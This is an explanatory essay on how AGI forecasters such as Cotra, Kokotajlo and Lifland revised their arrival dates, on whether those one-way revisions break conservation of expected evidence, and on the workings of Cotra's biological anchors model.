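# Were the revisions foreseeable? How individual forecasters changed their AGI dates, and what the changes show about predictable updating

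## What AGI forecasters publish, and what would make a revision foreseeable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. People have estimated its arrival date for decades, and a few forecasters publish probabilities and revise them in public. From 2020 until 2025, their revisions nearly always moved towards earlier dates. This seems odd because someone who expects to hold an earlier date next year already has a reason to hold it today, so nobody should be able to predict which way a rational forecaster's next revision will go on average. Whether these forecasters broke that rule depends on what each of them published, for which milestone, and what anyone could have known at the time.

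Five forecasters have records long enough to examine. Ajeya Cotra wrote a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, that estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparison with brains and evolution ("biological anchors"). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform. Kokotajlo and Lifland both belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and worked together on the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his AGI date since 1999. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of AGI by 2028 for well over a decade.

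### One distribution, several dates

A careful AGI forecast is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to each year or period, and usually some probability to "never". Suppose a forecaster publishes the following forecast for some milestone at the start of 2027.

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
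| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. Here that is halfway through 2030, when the running total passes 50%. A forecast also gives the probability of arrival by a fixed date. For the end of 2028 this is 30%, so the forecaster gives a 70% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of the most likely year. The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long late tail. The years after 2030 hold 45% of the probability, but none of them is as likely as 2028. The forecast has no average date, because part of the last row is "never".

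Real forecasts have the same shape. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, which leaves about a fifth of the probability after 2100. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, warned on his blog Cold Takes that the report did not pinpoint the most likely year.

If the invented forecaster learns that progress has slowed slightly and moves three percentage points from 2029 and three from 2030 into 2031–2035, the median slips to early 2031. The mode is still 2028, and the chance of AGI by the end of that year is still 30%. Whether the forecaster has "pushed back the date" therefore depends on which number a reporter uses.

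According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the start of the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing *AI 2027*. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his mode, the year he considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers still confused the two. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction from January 2026, lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers that compared the old mode with a newer number of a different kind. The newer number usually came from running a computer model with every parameter set to its median value, which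 can give a different result from the median of the model's full set of simulations. Several articles also presented results from Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view.

Forecasters share the fault with journalists. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors had written down what they thought most likely, and acknowledged that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

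Turning a fixed-date probability into a median causes a different problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus in 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040. By early 2020 he had raised it to 40%. He published no median either time. The AI Futures Project later inferred medians of roughly 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points became a shift of about twenty years. Where a distribution is nearly flat, a modest change of opinion moves the median a long way, so the largest changes in the early records are also the least certain.

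### Milestones, and how a change of milestone can pass for a change of mind

Cotra's 2020 milestone was Transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect is at least as large as the industrial revolution's. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she measured this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. An AI qualifies if it would speed up growth that much once firms used it wherever that was profitable, regardless of how it compares with human experts.

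The AI Futures Project defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also forecasts two milestones that it expects AI companies to reach before then. An Automated Coder (AC) exists once a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI.

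Forecasters cannot directly measure how far away an AC is, so they work from things they can measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert about five hours. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, each unit counts double. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how their original model used time horizons to set the effective compute that an AC would require. They concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does.

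With this many milestones, one person may give two different dates without having changed their mind. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 for TED-AI and late 2029 for an AC, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A reader who saw one figure in January and the other in February could have mistaken the gap of about a year for a revision. The same update reports that his AC median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 over the following three months, which is a real revision because the milestone is the same.

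Older entries are harder to compare because they use different milestones. Kokotajlo's figure for November 2020 is a 50% chance by 2030 of the "point of no return", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains as the moment after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out. Kokotajlo's figure for November 2023 is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The AI Futures Project plots both as AGI medians, with the original wording alongside. The plotted median fell from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, one of the two largest steps in Kokotajlo's record, but the milestone changed at the same time and the 2050 figure is inferred. Much of the fall may still have been a change of mind, but the published figures do not show how much.

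Forecasters also change a term's definition while keeping its name. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, published with *AI 2027*, defined an SAR as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The November 2026 definition is instead based on which team a company would rather have. A system might meet one definition some months before the other, which matters when forecasters are debating differences of months.

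The overview below gives each forecaster's first and latest dates. Cotra's latest date comes from a summary of her February 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's latest dates come from the joint forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development.

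| Forecaster | First forecast | Milestone then | Latest forecast | Milestone now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020: median 2052 | TAI | February 2026: early 2030s | AI better than the best humans at any remote computer task |
| Kokotajlo | 2018: median about 2070, inferred from 30% by 2040 | Human-machine intelligence parity | November 2026: likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | SAR; TED-AI |
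| Lifland | 2021: median about 2060 | TAI | November 2026: likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | SAR; TED-AI |
| Kurzweil | 1999: 2029 | Human-level machine intelligence | Still 2029 | Much the same |
| Legg | About 2011: 50% by 2028 | Human-level AI | Still 2028 | A minimal form of AGI |

The first and last dates in Cotra's and Lifland's rows are for different milestones, so the difference between them overstates or understates the revision by an unknown amount. Kokotajlo's row is a little better, since in 2018 he read the Metaculus question as meaning something like TED-AI. Comparisons over short periods are the safest. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and by November he thought one likely in 2027. His forecast for that single milestone moved by about a year in under three months.

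### Conservation of expected evidence

The rule that the revisions seem to break is conservation of expected evidence: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it that name. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation or of iterated expectations, as LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning, points out. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, it reads

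P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has turned up.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2035, and an 80% chance that some AI system manages a month-long software project on its own within a year. If one does, the forecaster will raise the TED-AI probability to 45%; if none does, the forecaster will lower it to 20%. The likely small rise balances the unlikely large fall, so the average is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%, the same as the forecaster's current probability.

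If the forecaster had planned to fall only to 35% on bad news, the average would have been 43%, and 40% would have been the wrong forecast for today. A series of forecasts that follows the rule is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything known now, equals its current value.

The rule applies strictly to the probability of a fixed statement, such as "AGI will arrive by the end of 2035", but less strictly to median dates, which make up most of the records.

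### Three claims about one-way revisions

People who complain that AGI forecasters "keep updating in the same direction" may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that the revisions all went one way. Kokotajlo's median, for example, went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, with no revision to a later date. This claim is only about the dates, so it is true regardless of what he knew at the time.

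Saying that the direction of a revision was likely in advance is a stronger claim, but it still doesn't imply a mistake. The forecaster in the example had an 80% chance of revising upwards, knew it, and was right to stay at 40%. Someone who faced five independent questions of that kind would have about a one-in-three chance of revising upwards every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and would then seem to others not to be learning from earlier revisions.

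Only the claim that the forecaster failed to use available information is an accusation of error. Suppose early trials of the month-long project had gone well, and the public results made E 95% likely instead of 80%. The later probabilities would then average 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 20%, or 43.75%. A forecaster still at 40% would be 3.75 points too low, and anyone who had read the results could have worked that out. A revision is foreseeable in this sense when someone could have inferred its average direction from information available before the forecaster made it. In symbols, if p₀ is the present probability and p₁ the next one, the expected value of p₁ − p₀ given that information is not zero. A probability that is likely to rise does not necessarily meet this condition, because a less likely but larger fall can bring the average change to zero.

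In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and the best model then stood at about five hours. By early March, METR had put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) went back over her arithmetic in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026, the faster doubling time since 2024 implied about 43, and the trend for 2025 alone implied about 54. She had taken the faster rate seriously in January without working out what it implied, and she concluded that her January median should have been higher.

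The material for the 43-hour figure was already public in January, which counts against the forecast. The strong result in February is not in itself evidence of a mistake. In her defence, the longer trend rested on more years of data, and it is easier to prefer the recent trend now that it has proved more accurate.

The November 2026 revision raises the same question on a larger scale. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz thought that many of the people now revising should have done so months before, since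 Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development. The 4% figure cannot settle whether the revision was foreseeable, because it measures surprise relative to the forecasters' own model, and Mowshowitz disputes whether that model had accounted for what the companies were saying.

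## What probability theory allows a rational forecaster to expect

Conservation of expected evidence follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability. It holds for average dates only under a condition that most AGI forecasts don't meet, and it need not hold for median dates.

### The probability of arrival by a fixed date

Let A be the statement "TED-AI arrives by the end of 2035". Over the next year the forecaster will receive exactly one of several possible signals, e₁ to eₙ. A signal can be anything the forecaster might learn, including that nothing much happened. Since exactly one signal occurs, the ways in which A could be true divide up among them:

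P(A) = P(A and e₁) + … + P(A and eₙ)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and e₁) equals P(A | e₁) × P(e₁), and likewise for the other signals, so

P(A) = P(A | e₁) × P(e₁) + … + P(A | eₙ) × P(eₙ)

Suppose next year's evidence will be exactly one of e₁, e₂ and so on. A forecaster who updates correctly will give an event A the probability P(A | e₁) after seeing e₁, or P(A | e₂) after seeing e₂. By the law of total probability, the average of these possible probabilities, weighted by how likely the forecaster now thinks each outcome is, equals the present probability of A. With p₀ for the present probability, p₁ for next year's and E[ ] for an expected value, this is E[p₁] = p₀. The same argument applies every year, so the series of probabilities is a martingale. The expected value of the probability ten years from now is therefore also p₀, which rules out even a slow expected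 drift.

The weights P(e₁), P(e₂) and so on are the forecaster's own probabilities, so an observer with better information may expect a different average. The derivation also assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing and conditions on everything learned. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023), a paper on betting against a forecaster over time, describes this as the standard simple account of how beliefs change. People also revise their forecasts after thinking harder or finding an arithmetic error, and the theorem does not cover those revisions.

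Under the rule, no forecaster can be certain that their probability will later rise above its present value. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose a forecaster at 40% were certain to exceed 40% at some later update, and we stop the series at the first update where that happens. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, the forecaster's average probability at that update is still 40%. But every possible value at that update is above 40%, so the average must be too, which is a contradiction.

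*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a more useful limit, which is that the chance of a probability ever growing x-fold is at most 1 in x. If a forecaster at 10% had a better than even chance of reaching 20%, those cases alone would bring the average above 10%, and the remaining cases couldn't bring it back down because no probability is below zero. In 2020 Cotra gave TAI a 10% chance by 2031, so she should have thought it at most 20% likely that she would ever raise that probability to 50%. A fivefold rise is therefore mild evidence that one forecaster was not updating rationally. Fivefold rises by ten forecasters would be strong evidence if the forecasters had independent evidence, but AGI forecasters all see the same AI systems.

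### Earlier versions of the rule

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay takes its main example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretend to be virtuous. They therefore held that P(guilt | good life) and P(guilt | bad life) were both higher than P(guilt), which is impossible because P(guilt) is an average of the two. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also allows for lopsided evidence, as in the earlier example of a month-long software project.

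The idea of conservation of expected evidence is older than its 2007 name. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle in the 1980s and returned to it in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). Under this principle, your present probability for A, given that your future probability for A will be x, should also be x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives conservation of expected evidence. Van Fraassen did not assume that people update by conditioning on evidence, so Reflection also constrains people who change their minds in other ways. Statisticians reached a similar principle by way of preferences. *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, by Troffaes and Goldstein, builds on the idea that if you are sure you will later prefer one gamble to another, you should not prefer the other one now.

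Reflection has exceptions. Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he did not trust the judgement he would have once he heard the Sirens. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the principle as deference to an expert who happens to be one's future self, and amends it for cases where that self will have lost information. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues for a broader exception. He describes a student who is undecided about whether guns increase safety and is about to attend a liberal college, knowing that students there tend to leave with more liberal opinions. Dorst thinks the student can rationally stay at 50% while expecting to move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this. It argues that a student who expects to hear good arguments at the college should adjust now for their likely effect. If the student expects social pressure instead,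 they have reason to trust their future opinion less, and can reasonably stay at 50% without any new principle. A forecaster who is about to join a community where everyone expects AGI soon has to make the same distinction between good arguments and social pressure.

### Average dates and median dates

The rule also applies to estimates of quantities. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a Bayesian's present estimate of a quantity should equal their estimate of their own future estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in 2030 with probability 75% and in 2070 with probability 25%, which gives a mean date of 2040. If the forecaster then learns which date is correct, the mean will move ten years earlier with probability 75% or thirty years later with probability 25%, so the expected change is zero (0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30).

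This works only when the mean is finite, and a 1% chance of "never" makes it infinite. Replacing "never" with a date doesn't help, because the mean then depends mostly on the date chosen. If the forecaster uses the year 10,000, for example, that 1% adds about 80 years to the mean.

Excluding "never" makes the mean date finite, but the mean is then no longer a martingale. For example, a forecaster who gives 40% to 2030, 40% to 2060 and 20% to never has a mean date of 2045 if AGI arrives at all. The forecaster will soon learn whether AGI arrives in 2030. If it does, the mean becomes 2030; if not, it becomes 2060. Weighted at 40% and 60%, these average 2048, so the forecaster should expect the mean to move three years later, even without having made a mistake.

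A rational forecaster's median date can also be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose the next signal will either raise the chance of arrival by the current median date from 50% to 55%, with probability 0.8, or lower it to 30%, with probability 0.2. The expected chance is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%, the same as the current one, so the forecast is consistent with probability theory. But if the chance rises to 55%, the median moves to an earlier date, and this happens four times in five.

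After the revision, the new median date again has a 50% chance of arrival by then, and the next signal can again have an 80% chance of moving it earlier. If four revisions each independently have that chance, the probability that all four move the date earlier is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the median were equally likely to move either way, the probability would be 0.5⁴, or 0.06. Assuming even odds would therefore make an unremarkable run of four look like strong evidence against the forecaster.

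The average revision, in years, can also differ from zero. The invented forecast below uses the same two signals but includes more dates.

| | By end of 2031 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2034 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After good news (probability 0.8) | 50% | 55% | 65% | End of 2031 |
| After bad news (probability 0.2) | 25% | 30% | 50% | End of 2034 |
| Today | 45% | 50% | 62% | End of 2032 |

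In each of the three date columns, today's figure is the weighted average of the two above it, so the forecaster follows the rule at every date. Yet the median moves one year earlier with probability 0.8 and two years later with probability 0.2, an expected shift of nearly five months earlier. If the bad-news forecast instead reached 50% only in 2042, the expected shift would be more than a year later. An expected change in a median date therefore does not by itself show an error. Showing one requires the forecaster's probability of arrival by a fixed date, which many forecasters did not publish.

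### Yudkowsky's random walk

In April 2022, just after the community forecast date for a "weak AGI" question on Metaculus had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that a slightly better Bayesian updates six years before others, watches them slowly move in the same predictable direction, and can spend the rest of life on "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". The forecast date moved closer again in May, after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images and hold a conversation. Yudkowsky had not updated on Gato, and said that others could have reached the same conclusion earlier on their own.

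In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky had published no distribution of his own for anyone to score. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had a point about Gato, since DeepMind had only combined components already in the literature. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, said the main reason for waiting had been doubt that any laboratory would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, as the question required. Gato removed that doubt, and Johnston moved from 2034 to 2026. The revision may therefore have been timely as a forecast of that particular question, even if it was overdue as an opinion about AI progress.

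Yudkowsky's remark makes two claims. The first is that the Metaculus forecasters were ignoring information they already had, which could be true whatever pattern their revisions followed. The second is that a good reasoner's beliefs follow a random walk, in the ordinary sense of a path whose next step is as likely to go up as down. Such a path is a martingale, but most martingales are not random walks of this kind.

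Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* and the discussion below it show that two forecasters can both obey the martingale rule and still revise very differently. Thomas Kwa imagines someone who gives a 50% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until the answer is known. That takes 2,500 steps on average, or four to five a week if the evidence comes in evenly over ten years. A commenter named Lawrence described someone who also starts at 50%, but who thinks the catastrophe is equally likely in any week of the next ten years and will not happen after that. This person typically revises by about a tenth of a percentage point a week, nearly always downwards, with an even chance of one jump to 100% during the decade. Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that some reasonable models imply frequent one-point revisions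 and others do not.

### Lewis's three cases

Gregory Lewis's *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) is the most complete answer to the random-walk view. Lewis argues that a rational forecast only has to equal the average of the forecasts expected to follow it, and that their distribution around that average can be as lopsided as the evidence makes it. He describes three common situations that produce a lopsided distribution, though they do not all help AGI forecasters equally.

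The simplest case is an event that has the same chance of happening each year and a question with a deadline. If a head of state has a 10% chance of leaving office in any given year, the chance of it happening within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After a year without a departure, only four years are left and the chance is 34.4%. The forecaster will make this downward revision nine times in ten and will jump to 100% the rest of the time. The average forecast after a year is 0.9 × 34.4% + 0.1 × 100%, which is still 41%. A forecaster who went below 41% at the start because the forecast will probably fall would be overconfident.

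Applied directly to AGI, a constant-hazard model predicts revisions in the wrong direction, because each year without AGI lowers the probability that it arrives by a fixed date and pushes the median later. The model helps only when the hazard is an event that would *prevent* the milestone. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who expects an AI catastrophe unless a researcher first works out how to align AI with human aims. Every month without a solution makes this person slightly more pessimistic, and a credible solution would make them much less so.

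A forecast of AGI dates can have the same structure. Suppose AGI will arrive in five years if progress does not stall, and each year has a 20% chance of a stall that rules AGI out for decades. The probability of AGI in five years is 0.8⁵, or 33%. After each year without a stall it rises, to 41%, 51%, 64%, 80% and finally 100%. A stall at any point would bring it close to zero. The forecaster therefore has a one-in-three chance of making five upward revisions and no downward ones. One commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a similar history. The commenter started with a 30% probability that the trend in language models would stop, and their median then moved from about 2050 to the early 2030s, nearly always towards an earlier date.

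Lewis's next case is an election favourite. In January 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster who agrees should expect the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not, because he will probably win and the signs before an election usually point to the winner. Lewis suggests that good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. With those figures, the expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. A forecast above 50% should therefore tend to creep upwards, and one below 50% downwards.

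This case counts against most of the early AGI forecasts. Kokotajlo's 30% for human-machine parity by 2040, given in 2018, and Cotra's 10% for TAI by 2031 were both below one half. People holding those numbers should have expected them to fall more often than they rose, unless their evidence had some unusual structure. Carlsmith describes one such structure, crediting the researcher Katja Grace. People are travelling down a river by boat. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile on, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. Four times in five they will see no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they will probably live. This requires them to pass a likely step towards the danger before they learn anything about the unlikely one. A forecaster who thought that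 AI progress would probably continue for some years, but would probably not reach AGI by 2040, could have been in this position.

The last case is skewed quantities. Many quantities, such as waiting times and company values, have a hard minimum and a long tail above it. Lewis expects the average of such a forecast to drift towards the mode most of the time and occasionally jump far out along the tail. Most new start-ups fail, so a forecast of a start-up's value will usually fall towards zero, but in a few cases it will rise sharply. Human heights also have a minimum, but they don't fit this pattern because they are distributed almost symmetrically within each sex.

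Probability distributions for AGI dates have a long late tail, and their modes come before their medians, so the case of skewed quantities supports a run of revisions toward earlier dates better than the election case does. This support depends on the tail representing possibilities that evidence can rule out, such as current methods ceasing to work. If the tail represents general ignorance about the future, several years of good results need not shrink it much.

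### Objections to the defence

Lewis also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader there thought Yudkowsky had been criticising Metaculus for a particular failure over AI, and had never made a general claim about the direction of updates. Another answered that the wording was plainly about updating in general. Carlsmith finds the random-walk view in some of Yudkowsky's public comments but not in the 2007 essay. He thinks Yudkowsky knows the view should include the words "in expectation" but leaves them out.

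A stronger objection accepts Lewis's mathematics. Slow responses to evidence are a familiar fault in forecasting, and predictable revisions are more common among people who respond too slowly than among people who respond correctly, so seeing such revisions should raise the suspicion that a forecaster is slow. The reader who made this point guessed a likelihood ratio of two to one for Metaculus, but admitted that the number was invented. That ratio would move someone from even odds to a two-in-three belief that the forecasters were slow. Metaculus as a whole shows little sign of the fault. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that a rise one day tended to precede a small fall the next, rather than another rise. This pattern may not hold for AGI questions, which stay open for decades.

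*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* discusses a more specific symptom of error, which Yudkowsky experienced when he learned about a subject and then realised that almost any specific fact about it would have moved his opinion the same way. Skew does not justify this pattern, because if every possible signal would raise the probability, the average probability after the signal is higher than the probability before it. A person in that position has made the same mistake as the accusers Spee described.

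Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in one of Carlsmith's own earlier forecasts. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 8% once such systems exist. When Carlsmith imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, 8% seemed much too low. Seeing this required no new evidence, because the higher number was implicit in how Carlsmith already expected to judge the risk when such machines arrived. A forecaster of AGI dates can make the same check by asking what date they would give if the next few years went as they expect.

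A steady trend in a forecaster's revisions can also be a sign that they have moved too far. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines hearing that one person after another has come to believe some technical claim. Each conversion is a little evidence, but if all the converts rely on the same result, counting each one separately overstates the evidence. A forecaster who notices the trend should then move part of the way back, since extrapolating it would make the error worse. This matters for AGI forecasters, who read one another and often cite the same few measurements.

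In hindsight, forecast revisions can show a trend that nobody could have expected beforehand. As another reader of Lewis's essay pointed out, successive estimates of a quantity tend to approach its true value, so an unusually effective vaccine will look better and better as the trials come in. The earlier two-signal example shows the size of this effect. Before anyone knows whether the milestone will arrive by the original median date, good news has a probability of 80%, and the average revised forecast that it will arrive by then is 50%. If it does arrive by then, good news was 88% likely and the average revised forecast was 52%. If it does not, the figures are 72% and 48%. A reader who now believes that AGI is close will therefore see a drift in the old forecasts that the forecasters had no reason to expect.

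Lewis also warns against the opposite inference, that whoever held the extreme view first must have been the better forecaster. Suppose the consensus gives 90% to each of ten events and is exactly right, so that nine happen. If someone says 99% each time, the consensus will move toward their forecast on nine of the ten questions. They will still have a worse Brier score, 0.196 against 0.180 (the score is a standard measure of squared error, and lower is better). By the same argument, a forecaster who gave very early AGI dates in 2015 does not get full credit just because other people's medians have been moving earlier since then.

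### What the defence commits a forecaster to

A run of revisions in one direction can be rational if the possible revisions are skewed, so that the probable ones are smaller, in percentage points, than the improbable ones in the other direction. In the example with two signals, the upward steps are five points and the downward step is twenty. A forecaster who defends a one-way run on these grounds should have a record in which the frequent moves are small, and should respond to disappointing news with a large revision. Big jumps in the usual direction are hard to reconcile with this defence. For instance, a rational forecaster at 50% can't have given a jump to 80% more than a five-in-eight chance, because the average of the possible later forecasts would then exceed 50% even if all the others were 0%.

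The defence also weakens as the run of revisions toward earlier dates grows. If each revision has an 80% chance of moving the date earlier, the probability that all of them do is 11% for ten revisions and about 1% for twenty. Revisions that respond to the same piece of news count as one, so publishing more often doesn't by itself lengthen the run.

Finally, the forecaster must have assigned some probability to the bad news before it failed to arrive. Someone who says in 2026 that a stall in progress would have pushed their median date decades later is relying on a probability of a stall that they may not have held in 2020. The best evidence is a statement from the time in which the forecaster named the disappointing result, estimated its probability, and gave the date they would move to if it happened.

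## The record of Ajeya Cotra, author of the biological anchors report

Cotra published a model with its spreadsheet in 2020 and, two years later, a list of reasons her forecast had changed. Her record therefore shows how much of a large revision came from events rather than from rethinking.

### How the model reached a date

In the report, Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train a single "transformative model", which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. Such a model would have TAI's economic effect once firms were running many copies of it. She compared the computation that training would require with the computation a developer could buy in each future year. She measured both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

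Cotra started by estimating how much computation the brain does. She told the AXRP podcast that a synapse fires about once a second and that she counted each firing as one to ten FLOP, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Neurons may also compute internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so this would matter only if each neuron did about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Carlsmith, then her colleague, had defended the figure in a separate report.

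She then used her estimate of the brain's computation to estimate how much a transformative model would need. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (a camera is bulkier than an eye and records less detail), so she multiplied the brain figure by about 100. She then divided by ten because a transformative model would not need every human ability. This gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the brain. A neural network that used this much computation would have roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Based on the trend in existing language models, it would need about 10¹³ data points.

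The hardest question was how much activity counts as one data point in training. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets a win or loss as feedback. Cotra called this interval the effective horizon length. If the interval is a thousand times longer, training needs a thousand times more computation. She had no direct measurements, so she used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

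Three other anchors used different comparisons. The medians below come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the report. Epoch AI is a group that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Like one human brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15–20% |
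| Genome | Only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

(Summaries of the report disagree on whether the short horizon had 20% and the long one 15%, or the reverse.)

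Cotra thought the weights she gave the anchors were the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics attacked them. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because existing systems learned much more slowly than people do. She also gave less weight to any route to transformative AI that would already have been cheap in 2020. She reasoned that if a million dollars were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would probably have done it, but she could infer nothing from the absence of a model that would cost $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that this ruled out their view in advance, and she partly agreed.

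The rest of the model projected three trends. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and she expected this to double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She expected progress in hardware and algorithms to level off eventually.

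A rough calculation compares the compute a developer could buy with the compute the anchors require. In 2050 a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a developer can spend about $500 billion, which pays for 2 × 10³² FLOP. Thirty years of better algorithms, halving the requirement every three years, make that equivalent to a thousand times as much compute at 2020 efficiency, or 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 60–65% of the weight, but part of the medium-horizon range is higher still. Cotra's full calculation gave a probability of about 47% by 2050 and reached 50% in 2052. For 2030, the rough calculation gives a little under 10²⁹ FLOP, which is enough for the lifetime anchor and not much else, and her probability for that year was about 8%.

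These are probabilities that somebody can afford the training run. TAI could come later if developers lacked data or governments intervened, or earlier if someone found a cheaper route. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out around the median. She gave TAI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She thought a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080 was defensible.

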